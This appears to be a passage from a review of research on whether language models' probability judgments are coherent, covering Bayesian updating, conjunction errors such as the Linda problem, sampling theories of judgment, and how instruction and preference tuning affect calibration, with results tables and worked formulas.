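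Suppose Austen is twice as probable as Dickens before the evidence and six times as probable after it. The observed update is log 3, or 1.10. If "subtle irony" is four times as probable for an Austen reader as for a Dickens reader, the expected update is log 4, or 1.39, so the model's update is in the right direction but too small.

OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the test material. It covers ten categories, each with at least five possibilities, 20 pieces of evidence and three opening conversations, for a total of 6,460 cases. The Bayesian coherence coefficient is the correlation between the expected and observed updates over these cases. The slope is the average change in the observed update for each unit of expected update, and would be 1 for a coherent model. The table shows the results for two models from each of the five families tested, with the smaller model's figure first.

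| Family | Parameters (billions) | Coefficient | Slope | Updates in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.14 and 1.61 | 0.477 and 0.595 | 0.351 and 0.329 | 64.4% and 67.9% |
| Pythia | 0.21 and 12.00 | 0.505 and 0.681 | 0.340 and 0.396 | 63.7% and 73.7% |
| Falcon 3 | 1.67 and 10.31 | 0.594 and 0.688 | 0.295 and 0.352 | 70.4% and 74.3% |
| Llama 3 | 1.24 and 8.03 | 0.658 and 0.739 | 0.381 and 0.457 | 73.8% and 74.7% |
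| Qwen 2.5 | 3.09 and 14.77 | 0.667 and 0.743 | 0.390 and 0.482 | 74.3% and 75.8% |

Across all the models tested, the coefficient correlated at 0.906 with the logarithm of the parameter count. It rose with size within every family, except that it fell between the two largest GPT-2 models. It also rose with scores on all six capability benchmarks, though two of these relationships were not statistically significant.

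The figure of 0.906 probably overstates the effect of size alone. The Llama model with 1.24 billion parameters scores higher than the GPT-2 model with 1.61 billion, and nearly as high as the Pythia model with 12 billion. GPT-2 and Pythia are older, and the families differ in training data as well as size. The comparison within Pythia is more informative because all the Pythia models were trained on the same text. Among them, the coefficient rose from 0.505 to 0.681. Imran and colleagues also measured four Pythia models at several points during training. The coefficient tended to increase, but the trend was not statistically significant.

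### Why squared error gave the opposite result

An earlier abstract of the same project, also titled *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, reported that larger models were less coherent. At that stage the researchers measured incoherence as the average squared difference between the expected and observed updates, which they called the Bayesian coherence error.

Imran and colleagues later showed that this measure favours models whose output contains little information. A model that has learned nothing and gives every token in its vocabulary the same probability, whatever the prompt, gets a perfect score. The evidence is equally probable for readers of Austen and Dickens, so the expected update is log 1 = 0. The names in each category have the same number of tokens, so they are equally probable before and after the evidence, and the observed update is also 0. The squared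 error is therefore 0, but the correlation is undefined because the model's updates never vary.

A less extreme version of the same effect can make larger models score worse. Suppose a small model's expected update is 0.4 and its observed update is 0.2, while a larger model's are 2.0 and 1.4. The larger model makes 70% of its expected update, compared with 50% for the small one. But its squared error is 0.36, nine times the small model's 0.04, because it distinguishes more sharply between the two authors.

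The published correlations and slopes imply that the squared error was about 0.57 of the variance of the expected updates for the smaller Llama model and 0.47 for the larger one, if average differences are negligible and the slopes are ordinary least-squares fits. But the larger model's expected updates would need to be only about 11% more spread out than the smaller model's for its raw squared error to be higher. When the researchers varied the models' temperature, the correlation changed less than the squared error did.

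### What the correlation misses

A correlation avoids this problem by ignoring the size of the updates. If the expected updates in four cases are 2, 1, −1 and −2, and the observed updates are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, the correlation is 1. Yet in the first case, a model that starts at 50% should move to 88% but moves only to 55%. The correlation also misses a constant bias, because adding the same amount to every observed update would not change it.

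The slopes show that every model updated too little. With a slope of 0.457, evidence that should multiply the odds by 10 typically multiplies them by about 2.9. Part of the shortfall may come from how the test measures evidence. The probability of a long phrase combines small differences over many tokens, and some of those differences concern wording more than authors, which could inflate the expected updates. Consistent with this, Imran and colleagues found lower slopes for less probable evidence, but they do not identify the cause.

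Some evidence suggests that models under-update in forecasting too. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) describes EvolveCast, a study that asked models for a probability before and after a news item, using 1,613 pairs of questions and news items. The EvolveCast researchers concluded that the changes tended to be too small. They used a human community's forecasts as their reference, so the result concerns accuracy rather than coherence. *Hearsay or Fact?* adds that the study's main text does not directly compare the size of the models' changes with the size of the human forecasters' changes.

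In both GPT-2 and Pythia, the larger model's updates correlated more strongly with those Bayes' theorem requires, but were smaller relative to them. Dividing a least-squares slope by the correlation gives the ratio of the spread of observed updates to the spread of expected ones. This ratio fell from 0.74 in the smaller model to 0.55 in the larger for GPT-2, and from 0.67 to 0.58 for Pythia. Whether the larger models are more coherent depends on whether the correlation or the size of the updates matters more for the purpose at hand.

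Even the best model updated in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. Many of these updates may be harmless, since some of the evidence deliberately favoured none of the possibilities, and a tiny update can easily have the wrong sign. But the share of wrong-direction updates barely changed between the two Llama models, from 26.2% to 25.3%, while their coefficient rose from 0.658 to 0.739. These limits also apply to later work that uses the coefficient, such as *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), which studies models playing games.

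### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, found a less favourable result on Bayes' rule when they compared OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo with its more capable successor, GPT-4. They asked both models to forecast future events, so they could not yet check the answers for accuracy. The models reasoned in writing before stating a number, and the researchers took the median of several runs.

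The four checks covered negation, paraphrase, monotonicity and Bayes' rule. The monotonicity check applies to quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the 100-metre world record. The table shows the share of question sets with a strong violation, meaning a score above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Check | Question sets | GPT-3.5, temperature 0 | GPT-4, temperature 0 | GPT-3.5, temperature 0.5 | GPT-4, temperature 0.5 |
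|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 175 | 52.6% | 10.9% | 58.9% | 8.6% |
| Paraphrase | 104 | 30.8% | 12.5% | 22.1% | 14.4% |
| Monotonicity | 50 | 42.0% | 16.0% | 26.0% | 12.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 51 | 68.6% | 58.8% | 64.7% | 74.5% |

GPT-4 was clearly more consistent on the first three checks. On Bayes' rule, it had five fewer strong violations than GPT-3.5 at temperature 0 and five more at temperature 0.5. The experiment used only 51 question sets, so it could have missed a modest improvement on Bayes' rule, but there was no sign of one as large as those on the other three checks. Random variation explains little of the inconsistency. When Fluri and colleagues repeated identical questions instead of paraphrasing them, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations.

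Much of the improvement on negation seems to come from reading the questions more accurately. GPT-3.5 often overlooked the word "not", or reasoned about the negated question correctly and then gave the probability of the original event. GPT-4 did not make these mistakes on the same questions.

The Bayes check was also stricter than the negation check. Its score is the square root of the gap between P(A|B)P(B) and P(B|A)P(A), so a gap of 0.04 reaches the threshold of 0.2. For example, a model that assigns 0.5 to A and 0.6 to B given A implies a probability of 0.30 that both events happen. If it also assigns 0.4 to B and 0.65 to A given B, it implies 0.26 for the same outcome. On the negation check, the sum of the two probabilities has to differ from 1 by 0.2 to score as badly. The stricter scoring helps explain why both models failed so often on Bayes' rule, though the average score also barely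 changed, from 0.28 to 0.25 at temperature 0.

Imran and colleagues suggest that the lack of improvement may come from using an error-based measure, which can penalize more confident models. That is possible, but the negation and paraphrase scores are also based on errors, and GPT-4 improved on both. The two studies also differ in more basic ways. One used the token probabilities of base models and short phrases about topics such as favourite authors, while the other used the stated probabilities of tuned models and questions about world events. A model could improve on one test without improving on the other, so the results do not contradict each other.

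Fluri and colleagues found that an improvement on one rule did not carry over to others. They instructed GPT-4 to write out the opposite of each question and answer the two together. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrase violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3% and Bayes violations from 58.8% to 68.6%. The Bayes increase again amounts to only five question sets.

### Larger models

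The evidence on coherence in base models stops at about 15 billion parameters, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues measured calibration in models of up to 72 billion. Imran and colleagues caution against extending their trend to larger or tuned models. They also did not test untrained networks, which would have shown how much of the coefficient comes from training.

Comparisons between tuned models of known size can also be misleading. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026) compares instruction-tuned Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The larger one violated the study's negation rule less often, but mainly because it more often committed to neither a statement nor its negation. Under that rule, a model that gives both a probability of 0.3 counts as perfectly coherent, although the complement rule requires the two probabilities to sum to 1.

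Comparing commercial models of different sizes also means comparing the training they received after pretraining. This applies to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and to Anthropic's smaller Haiku and larger Opus models, which researchers have compared on total probability. If the larger model gives more coherent answers, the cause could be its size, its preference tuning or its reasoning training. Isolating the effect of size would require a family of base models trained on the same text, like Pythia, but including models much larger than Pythia's maximum of 12 billion parameters.

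## Conjunction errors and other human-like violations

Psychologists studied incoherent probability judgments in people long before language models existed. Their best-known example is the Linda problem, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. People given this description judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement.

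When people read a description of a woman that suggests she is a feminist, and are asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller, they tend to choose the second option. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option cannot be more probable. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people judge how well each option fits the description instead of how probable it is. Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they might make the same conjunction error.

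### Choices and numbers

Researchers test for conjunction errors either by showing a model both options and asking which is more probable, or by asking for the probability of each and comparing the numbers.

The two tests can give different results for the same model. When the options appear side by side, a model can apply the rule without estimating anything, because one option visibly contains the other. In separate sessions it has no such cue, and might give "bank teller" 0.05 and "feminist bank teller" 0.08. A model can also fail the side-by-side test and pass the separate one. Next to the longer option, "Linda is a bank teller" can seem to mean that she is not a feminist. Under that reading, choosing the longer option doesn't break the rule, and the same model may give coherent numbers when the questions come separately.

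Random variation alone can produce conjunction errors in the numerical test. Suppose a model's answers average 0.30 for A and 0.28 for "A and B", and each answer varies independently around its average, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.03. The model is coherent on average, but it will give "A and B" the higher number in about 32% of trials. If the average for "A and B" were 0.10, this would almost never happen. Error rates therefore depend heavily on which events the researchers choose.

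### Recognizing the puzzle

A model may remember the answer to the Linda problem because the problem is so well known. Peruchini and Teixeira (2024), in *Analyzing Large language models chatbots*, tested this with the free versions of ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini. They wrote a new puzzle about Mary, a natural sciences student who is vegetarian, jogs and has three dogs. The options were that she is a waitress, or that she is a waitress and active in the environmental cause. Each chatbot answered each puzzle 68 times, always in a new conversation.

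ChatGPT-3.5 chose correctly in 98.5% of trials on the Linda problem and 42.6% on the Mary problem. Gemini's accuracy fell from 92.6% on Linda to 58.8% on Mary, but it clearly made the conjunction error in only about 9% of Mary trials. In another 32.4%, its answer was inconclusive, for example because it called the options equally probable.

Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Peek into Token Bias*, looked for the cues models were using. They gave nine models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, pairs of newly generated puzzles that differed in one detail. If the detail doesn't affect a model's performance, the model should solve only the original in about as many pairs as it solves only the changed version. If it solved only the original in 60 pairs and only the changed version in 20, for example, the difference would be about 4.5 standard deviations (40/√80), far more than chance would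 normally produce.

In one test, the prompt included a solved example. Every model did worse when the person in that example was called Bob instead of Linda, although the puzzle itself stayed the same. Models generally did better when the added event was unrelated to the description. For instance, one puzzle describes Kai as a community leader who is passionate about his cultural heritage. The longer option adds either a related event, that he participates in cultural preservation organizations, or an unrelated one, that he learns to play the ukulele. Replacing a celebrity's name with an ordinary one also helped.

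Jiang and colleagues conclude that such cues, more than reasoning, explain the models' success on these puzzles. The results clearly show that the cues affected performance. They are weaker evidence that the models had not learned the rule, since a model could have learned it but apply it unreliably, and do better when the puzzle includes a familiar name.

Even GPT-4 could get the puzzle wrong when it was reworded. In *Meaningless is better*, Chadimová, Jurášek and Kliegr (2024) described a woman with long hair and a colourful coat, reading in a café, and asked whether she was more likely to be an artist or an artist who likes to read. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 chose the longer option in all 60 runs, while Gemini declined to choose in 19 of its 20. The puzzle itself may partly explain the errors. GPT-4 reasoned that a woman reading in a café likes to read, and if that is nearly certain,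 the two options are almost equally probable.

Replacing the suggestive words with meaningless codes raised the number of correct answers from 0 to 27 out of 80, but the improvement varied by model and prompt. GPT-4 was right in all ten runs when the prompt also explained what kind of thing each code stood for, and in one of ten when it did not. Gemini was right in none of the ten runs with the explanation and all ten without it, while Llama 2 never chose correctly.

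### A consistent lean in the numbers

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, used the numerical test to test more than the conjunction rule. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 about 24 pairs of events, such as rainy and cold weather in England in 2025. Separate questions covered each event and combinations formed with "and", "or" and "not". They then combined the answers into expressions that equal zero for any coherent forecaster.

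- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B)
- P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)
- P(A and B) + P(A and not B) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B)

The average result was near zero for expressions with equal numbers of plus and minus terms, positive for those with one extra plus term, and higher still for those with two extra. Human answers show the same pattern. In effect, both people and models assign more total probability to the parts of an event than to the whole.

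In both families, the larger model deviated less from zero, though no model was fully coherent. The Llama comparison is better evidence about the effect of size, because OpenAI's two models may differ in many other ways.

Zhu and Griffiths also repeated each question five times at a temperature of 1. Answers varied most when their average was near 0.5 and least when it was near 0 or 1, an inverted-U pattern also found in human answers. The larger models' answers varied less.

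### The sampling explanation

Zhu and Griffiths explain both patterns with a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian sampler. A forecaster imagines a situation N times and counts how often the event happens. Before reporting a probability, the forecaster adds b imaginary cases in which it happens and b in which it does not, which represent a prior expectation that probabilities are moderate. If the event's underlying probability is p, the average report is

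(Np + b)/(N + 2b).

With N = 10 and b = 1, consider an event with probability 0.4 that consists of two non-overlapping parts with probability 0.2 each. The forecaster reports each part as 3/12 = 0.25 and the whole as 5/12 = 0.417, so the reported parts sum to 0.083 more than the whole. In general, every plus term in an expression adds b/(N + 2b) and every minus term subtracts it. With these values, one extra plus term gives an average of 0.083 and two give 0.167. The complement rule still holds on average. For example, the forecaster reports probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8 as 0.25 and 0.75, which sum to 1.

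The variance of the reports is Np(1 − p)/(N + 2b)², which produces the inverted U. The standard deviation is about 0.13 at p = 0.5 and 0.08 at p = 0.1. Increasing N reduces both the deviations and the variance, which matches the difference between the smaller and larger models.

The formula alone does not explain conjunction errors. It pulls every probability towards 0.5 but, like sharpening, keeps them in the same order, so "A and B" stays below A on average. The theory accounts for these errors by assuming that people draw fewer samples for conjunctions (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026, *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*). Suppose A has a probability of 0.10 and "A and B" has 0.08. With ten samples for A, four for the conjunction, and b = 1, the average reports are 0.17 for A and 0.22 for "A and B".

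Zhu and Griffiths did not observe any sampling inside the models. They conjecture that predicting the next word can amount to inferring an underlying probability. A rival theory fits the averages equally well. In this theory, people count samples without adding imaginary cases, but noise flips each sample with probability d. The average report is then (1 − 2d)p + d, which equals the sampler's when d = b/(N + 2b).

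An even simpler behavior, always answering 0.5, would produce a similar pattern, with scores of 0.5 on expressions with one extra plus term and 1 on those with two. Zhu and Griffiths acknowledge this and reply that models rarely give a fixed answer, but a general tendency toward moderate numbers would be enough to produce the pattern. The larger models' smaller deviations could therefore mean only that they gave answers near 0 and 1 more often.

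### GPT-5 and human forecasters

Imannezhad and colleagues compared GPT-5, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in August 2025, with 553 people who had answered questions before the 2020 US presidential election. The questions asked how likely Joe Biden or Donald Trump was to win particular states and combinations of states. They ran GPT-5 once for each person, giving it that person's age, gender, education and home state, and asked it the same 78 questions.

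| Measure | People | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap from 1 for an event and its complement | 0.248 | 0.00004 |
| "And" questions with a conjunction error | 58.5% | 18.8% |
| "Or" questions rated below one of their parts | 57.5% | 18.7% |
| Conjunction errors in which "A and B" exceeded both A and B | 37.0% | 0.5% |

GPT-5's conjunction error rate fell further, to 12.9%, when the researchers repeated the test with unnamed candidates in the 2028 election. Its low error rate therefore did not come from knowing who had won.

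The near-perfect complement score is weaker evidence of coherence than it looks, because GPT-5 had access to its seven most recent answers. The six questions about single states came first, so when GPT-5 gave Biden's chance in Ohio after Trump's, it could subtract the earlier number from 100. By the fourteenth question, it no longer had access to any single-state answers, so it could not check most combinations against them. The conjunction results are therefore closer to a test of independent answers, although GPT-5 still had access to its answers for some related combinations.

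GPT-5 runs with more conjunction errors also had more "or" errors, with a correlation of 0.97, while the two kinds of error were almost uncorrelated in people, at 0.03. Imannezhad and colleagues see this as support for a theory that applies the mathematics of quantum mechanics to judgment. In that theory, the order in which someone considers two events affects the result. But they caution that the low error rates may have produced the correlation.

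The complement rule offers a simpler explanation. Suppose GPT-5 gives "Biden wins Ohio" 0.30 and "Biden wins Ohio and Michigan" 0.32, which is a conjunction error. If its probabilities for an event and its complement always sum to 1, it must give "Trump wins Ohio" 0.70 and "Trump wins Ohio or Michigan" 0.68, which is an "or" error. Each conjunction error then has a corresponding "or" error, and vice versa. This would account for both the correlation and the nearly identical error rates.

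Small inconsistencies could also explain why "A and B" almost never exceeded both A and B. If one candidate is almost certain to win Missouri, the probability of winning both Missouri and Ohio should be only slightly below the probability of winning Ohio. An error of one or two points could push the joint estimate above the estimate for Ohio, but it would take a much larger error to push it above the estimate for Missouri too.

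### Reasoning with "probably"

Newer models can still make mistakes with words that express uncertainty. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models with yes/no questions about sentences containing words such as "probably", "might" and "must". The benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering 13 patterns of inference. The researchers turned off written reasoning wherever a model allowed it, so the results mostly concern immediate answers.

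Two of the patterns involve conjunctions. One is the conjunction rule in words: if Savir and Ashwin will probably both be at a party, then Savir will probably be there. The other is an invalid inference from "Savir will probably be there" and "Ashwin will probably be there" to "both will probably be there". Two independent events that each have probability 0.6 have only a 0.36 chance of both happening. Accepting this inference differs from the Linda error because it does not require giving the conjunction a higher probability than either part.

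Testing both patterns reveals which models favor one answer regardless of the question. Hasan and colleagues measure this bias over the whole benchmark by subtracting a model's accuracy when "no" is correct from its accuracy when "yes" is correct. A model that always answers "yes" scores +1. In the table, the conjunction rule has two figures, one from asking about the first name and the other from asking about the second. The invalid inference also has two, one from stories about two people at one event and the other from stories about one person doing two things.

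| Model | Accepts the conjunction rule | Rejects the invalid inference | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 0.6 billion | 100%, 99% | 0%, 0% | +0.84 |
| Qwen 3, 14 billion | 90%, 98% | 100%, 4% | −0.39 |
| Qwen 3, 32 billion | 97%, 99% | 83%, 59% | −0.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 32 billion | 100%, 100% | 27%, 4% | +0.73 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | −0.20 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 23%, 66% | 95%, 94% | −0.34 |
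| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82%, 95% | 99%, 100% | −0.25 |

The smallest Qwen model answers "yes" to almost every question, which makes it appear to follow the conjunction rule. GPT-5.4-mini has the opposite problem. Only Google's Gemma 4 answers every conjunction question correctly, but its accuracy depends on how a question is phrased. Across the whole benchmark, it was right on only 37% of questions that asked about an invalid inference in negated form, such as "Is it false that…?"

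Hasan and colleagues score each model by the lower of its two accuracies, to prevent bias from inflating the results. Random guessing would score 0.5, and only nine of the 29 models did better. Some negated questions are ambiguous, since "Is it not correct that…?" can invite agreement. But even when all negated questions are excluded, only ten models score above 0.5.

Yes/no bias tended to fall with size in three families, though not steadily in any of them. In Qwen 3 it fell from 0.84 in the smallest model to 0.17 in the largest, while accuracy rose from 55% to 72%. In DeepSeek-R1, a family trained to reason, the size of the bias was 0.39 at 7 billion parameters, 0.82 at 14 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. This is weak evidence that scale makes bias worse, because the 7-billion-parameter model gave no clear answer to 61.5% of the questions, which limits how large its measured bias can be,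 and the bias fell between the two larger models.

Hasan and colleagues argue that their results contradict the claim that GPT-5 has a consistent internal model of probability. But they did not test GPT-5, and they asked for immediate yes/no answers, whereas Imannezhad and colleagues asked for numbers and left GPT-5's reasoning on.

### What has improved

Newer models do more than recognize the Linda problem. GPT-5's low error rate on the 2028 questions is hard to attribute to remembering a puzzle, and some of the 2026 models handle both conjunction patterns well on generated sentences. Older models also improved from one release to the next. *Do Large Language Models reason like us?* reports that, on new versions of the Linda problem, the responses of OpenAI's models from GPT-3 to GPT-4 followed three patterns closely linked to the models' release dates. It is harder to say how much the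 error rate has fallen, because Imannezhad and colleagues did not give their questions to an older model.

The cause is also unclear, because none of these experiments varies a model's size, preference tuning or reasoning training while holding the other two fixed. Zhu and Griffiths come closest to isolating the effect of size, with their two Llama models.

Chadimová and colleagues found that models that reasoned step by step were less prone to bias than those that answered immediately. *Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (Guiomar, Torre and colleagues, 2026) found that extended reasoning was the main factor behind strong performance on a task of gathering and combining evidence. But performance on that task measures how close a model comes to the best possible decisions, so improving it does not guarantee fewer conjunction errors.

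The evidence on preference tuning is even less direct. Chadimová and colleagues cite a finding that RLHF made models' behaviour roughly twice as similar to human behaviour. If that similarity extended to probability judgments, tuning could increase conjunction errors, but a general measure of human likeness can't establish that. A direct test would ask the same new questions, in separate sessions, of a base model and versions of it with preference tuning and reasoning training, and would repeat each question to separate consistent errors from noise.

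## Preference tuning

Preference tuning usually penalizes the model for drifting from the starting model, which limits how far the reward can move its probabilities. The strength of this penalty largely determines how overconfident the tuned model becomes.

### How a reward changes a probability

Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023), in *SuperHF*, give the standard RLHF objective, which training tries to maximize:

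average reward − β Σ p(x) log(p(x)/p₀(x)).

Here p₀(x) and p(x) are the probabilities of reply x before and after tuning. The sum is the KL divergence, a measure of drift that is zero when the two models agree. The number β sets how much drift costs. The model that maximizes this objective has

p(x) = p₀(x) exp(R(x)/β) / Z,

where R(x) is the reward for reply x, and Z makes the probabilities sum to 1.

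The formula is easy to derive when only two replies are possible. Suppose the first reply has probability q₀ before tuning and q afterwards, and earns g more reward than the second. The slope of the objective is g − β(logit q − logit q₀), so the maximum is where

logit q = logit q₀ + g/β.

Tuning therefore adds g/β to the log-odds, whatever the starting probability. If the first reply starts at a probability of 0.7 and g is 1, a β of 0.5 multiplies its odds of 7 to 3 by e², or about 7.4, which raises its probability to 0.945. A β of 2 would raise it only to 0.79, and a β of 0.1 would raise it above 0.9999.

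Developers usually train the reward model so that a reward gap of g between two replies predicts that raters will prefer the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵍ). A gap of 1 therefore predicts that 73% of raters will prefer it. If the two replies start out equally probable, the tuned model also gives the better one a probability of 73% when β is 1, but 88% when β is 0.5. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, call this excess over the raters' split "preference collapse". They argue that it carries over to exam questions, where a tuned model puts nearly all its probability on one option whether or not that option is correct.

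Direct methods such as DPO treat β log(p(x)/p₀(x)) as the reward, the same formula rearranged. Training only approximates the optimum. When Mukobi and colleagues tried many settings for RLHF, 37% of the runs diverged and only 15% increased the reward.

### When one temperature undoes the damage

When there are two possible answers, a temperature of T divides the log-odds by T. A temperature of 2.5 brings the 0.945 in the example back to about 0.76, close to the original 0.7. The match is partly luck, because dividing the log-odds does not generally undo an addition to them. If tuning adds 2 to the log-odds of answers that start at 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90, they rise to 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. A temperature of 2.5 lowers them to 0.71, 0.76 and 0.84, which is too high for the first and too low for the last. If the reward favours an answer that started at 0.3, the same addition makes it the more probable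 answer, and temperature cannot correct this because it does not change the order.

A single temperature can restore every original probability only if the reward gap g is proportional to the original log-odds. If g = c × logit q₀, the new log-odds are (1 + c/β) times the old ones, so the right temperature is 1 + c/β. This uniform sharpening could happen if raters tended to prefer the answers that were already most likely under the model.

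An early experiment suggests that adjusting the temperature can repair most of the damage RLHF does to calibration. Kadavath and colleagues found that a model trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless was very poorly calibrated, but setting its temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three evaluations. They also cite earlier work in which RLHF models scored about the same on gender bias as a base model run at a lower temperature. They describe their test as a quick experiment and warn that more intensive training might do damage that no temperature can repair.

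Researchers soon found a similar loss of calibration in larger models. Xiao and colleagues cite GPT-4, which OpenAI's 2023 technical report described as less well calibrated after RLHF. Also in 2023, Tian and colleagues found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

These models are now several generations old. Xiao and colleagues report more recent figures for four openly available models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They combined three sets of multiple-choice questions, on general academic subjects, medicine and elementary science, and measured each model's confidence by the probabilities it gave the answer letters. They then fitted a temperature and tested it on new questions from the same mix and on ARC-Challenge, a separate set of science questions. The table gives the expected calibration error before and after the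 temperature change.

| Model | Tuning, according to Xiao and colleagues | Same mix of questions | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | DPO | 0.195 and 0.113 | 0.121 and 0.068 |
| Vicuna-7B | RLHF | 0.142 and 0.060 | 0.085 and 0.022 |
| OLMo 2 7B | DPO | 0.156 and 0.067 | 0.133 and 0.116 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 0.201 and 0.080 | 0.132 and 0.099 |

On familiar kinds of question, the temperature removed between 42% and 60% of the error. On ARC-Challenge, it removed 74% for Vicuna but only 12% for OLMo and 25% for Mistral. If tuning had sharpened the probabilities uniformly, the same temperature would have removed more of the error and worked about equally well on both sets. Tuning seems to have changed these models' probabilities less regularly than in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment.

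Xiao and colleagues chose these four models partly because they were badly calibrated, and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because its calibration was decent. Their figures therefore show how bad the damage can be, but they can't establish how common it is or support the paper's claim that poor calibration is a universal issue for tuned models.

The comparison is mostly missing for the leading commercial models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, examined the public reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. The reports for all nine included results on dozens of benchmarks, but none included calibration. The paper presents this as an illustration, not a full survey, and names the GPT-4 report as an earlier exception.

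### Which stage does the harm

Comparing a base model with its finished chat version cannot isolate the effect of preference tuning, because the model usually goes through instruction tuning first. Zhu and colleagues measured the two stages separately on LLaMA-7B and found that instruction tuning caused the harm.

Zhu and colleagues compared two collections of instructions and replies, cut to the same size: Alpaca, which an OpenAI model generated, and OpenAssistant, which volunteers wrote. Training on Alpaca damaged calibration more. They suggest this is because its examples are more alike, though they call this mostly intuition. The model trained on OpenAssistant was at first better calibrated than the base model on the MMLU exam, possibly because it had become better at following the instructions, but its calibration soon got worse with further training.

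Instruction tuning harms calibration even though it uses the same penalty as pretraining. In this experiment, the model went through a small collection of examples three times. Each request in such a collection usually has one reply, so the model lowers its penalty by giving that reply a probability close to 1. It can learn to be certain in general as well as on those examples. Zhu and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because calibration worsened with nearly every extra pass. The harm was much smaller with LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of added ones.

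Zhu and colleagues then applied RLHF to the model trained on Alpaca. Three further passes caused no significant additional calibration error. However, they again used LoRA, which had limited the harm from instruction tuning. The rankings used for the reward came from GPT-4 instead of people, and the model was already overconfident when RLHF began. The experiment therefore shows that a light form of RLHF need not make an overconfident model's calibration worse, but it provides little evidence about heavier training or about a model that is still well calibrated.

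The Vicuna-7B result in the table may support Zhu and colleagues. Xiao and colleagues list the model as tuned with RLHF, but Mukobi and colleagues name Vicuna among the models that developers built with supervised tuning. If this is also true of the version that Xiao and colleagues tested, its calibration error of 0.142 arose without preference tuning.

The form of the drift penalty may also affect calibration. In the RLHF objective, each log ratio is weighted by the tuned model's own probabilities, so the penalty for abandoning a reply is limited. If the starting model gives two replies probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, moving all the probability to the first adds a penalty of only β × log(1/0.7), or about 0.36β. Mukobi and colleagues propose a method that reverses the roles of the two models, so the weights come from the starting model. The penalty then grows without limit as the tuned model's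 probability for any reply the starting model could give approaches zero. Their method also replaces reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's highest-scoring replies, and they report better calibration than with RLHF. Because the method makes both changes at once, the result does not show which of them helped. It does suggest that the damage to calibration depends partly on how developers optimize for the reward.

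### Stated confidence in tuned models

A tuned model can state reasonable probabilities even when its token probabilities are too extreme. Tian and colleagues compared two ways of measuring the confidence of five tuned models. One was to sample ten answers to each question and take the share of the most common one, since most of the companies did not provide token probabilities. The other was to ask the model to state a probability along with its answer. They also asked for four guesses with a probability for each, and used the most probable guess.

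The table gives the calibration error for the sampled share, the stated probability with one guess, and the stated probability with four guesses, in that order. TriviaQA contains trivia questions, SciQ contains science exam questions, and TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140, 0.068, 0.054 | 0.256, 0.234, 0.065 | 0.451, 0.389, 0.203 |
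| GPT-4 | 0.078, 0.024, 0.041 | 0.219, 0.201, 0.056 | 0.445, 0.350, 0.198 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074, 0.049, 0.075 | 0.216, 0.265, 0.151 | 0.432, 0.440, 0.372 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089, 0.072, 0.072 | 0.181, 0.204, 0.048 | 0.409, 0.345, 0.274 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151, 0.071, 0.069 | 0.266, 0.196, 0.105 | 0.405, 0.386, 0.231 |

The stated probability was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 comparisons when the model gave one guess, and in 14 when it gave four. Tian and colleagues note that people also become less overconfident when they have to consider alternatives.

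Better calibration did not always mean more informative confidence. Tian and colleagues also computed Brier scores after fitting a temperature to each method, which removes most of the general overconfidence, so these scores depend largely on whether the model is more confident when it is right. On TriviaQA, the sampled share scored better than the one-guess stated probability for four of the five models (0.156 versus 0.186 for Llama-2-70B-Chat). On TruthfulQA, the stated probability scored better for all five.

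Sampling also puts the first method at a small disadvantage. If a model is evenly split between two answers, the more common one makes up 62% of ten samples on average, so the method overstates confidence. Tian and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement with 20 samples from GPT-3.5, so the small sample size probably explains little of the difference. They ran the Claude models on a default setting that excludes unlikely tokens, which would make the sampled answers agree more often.

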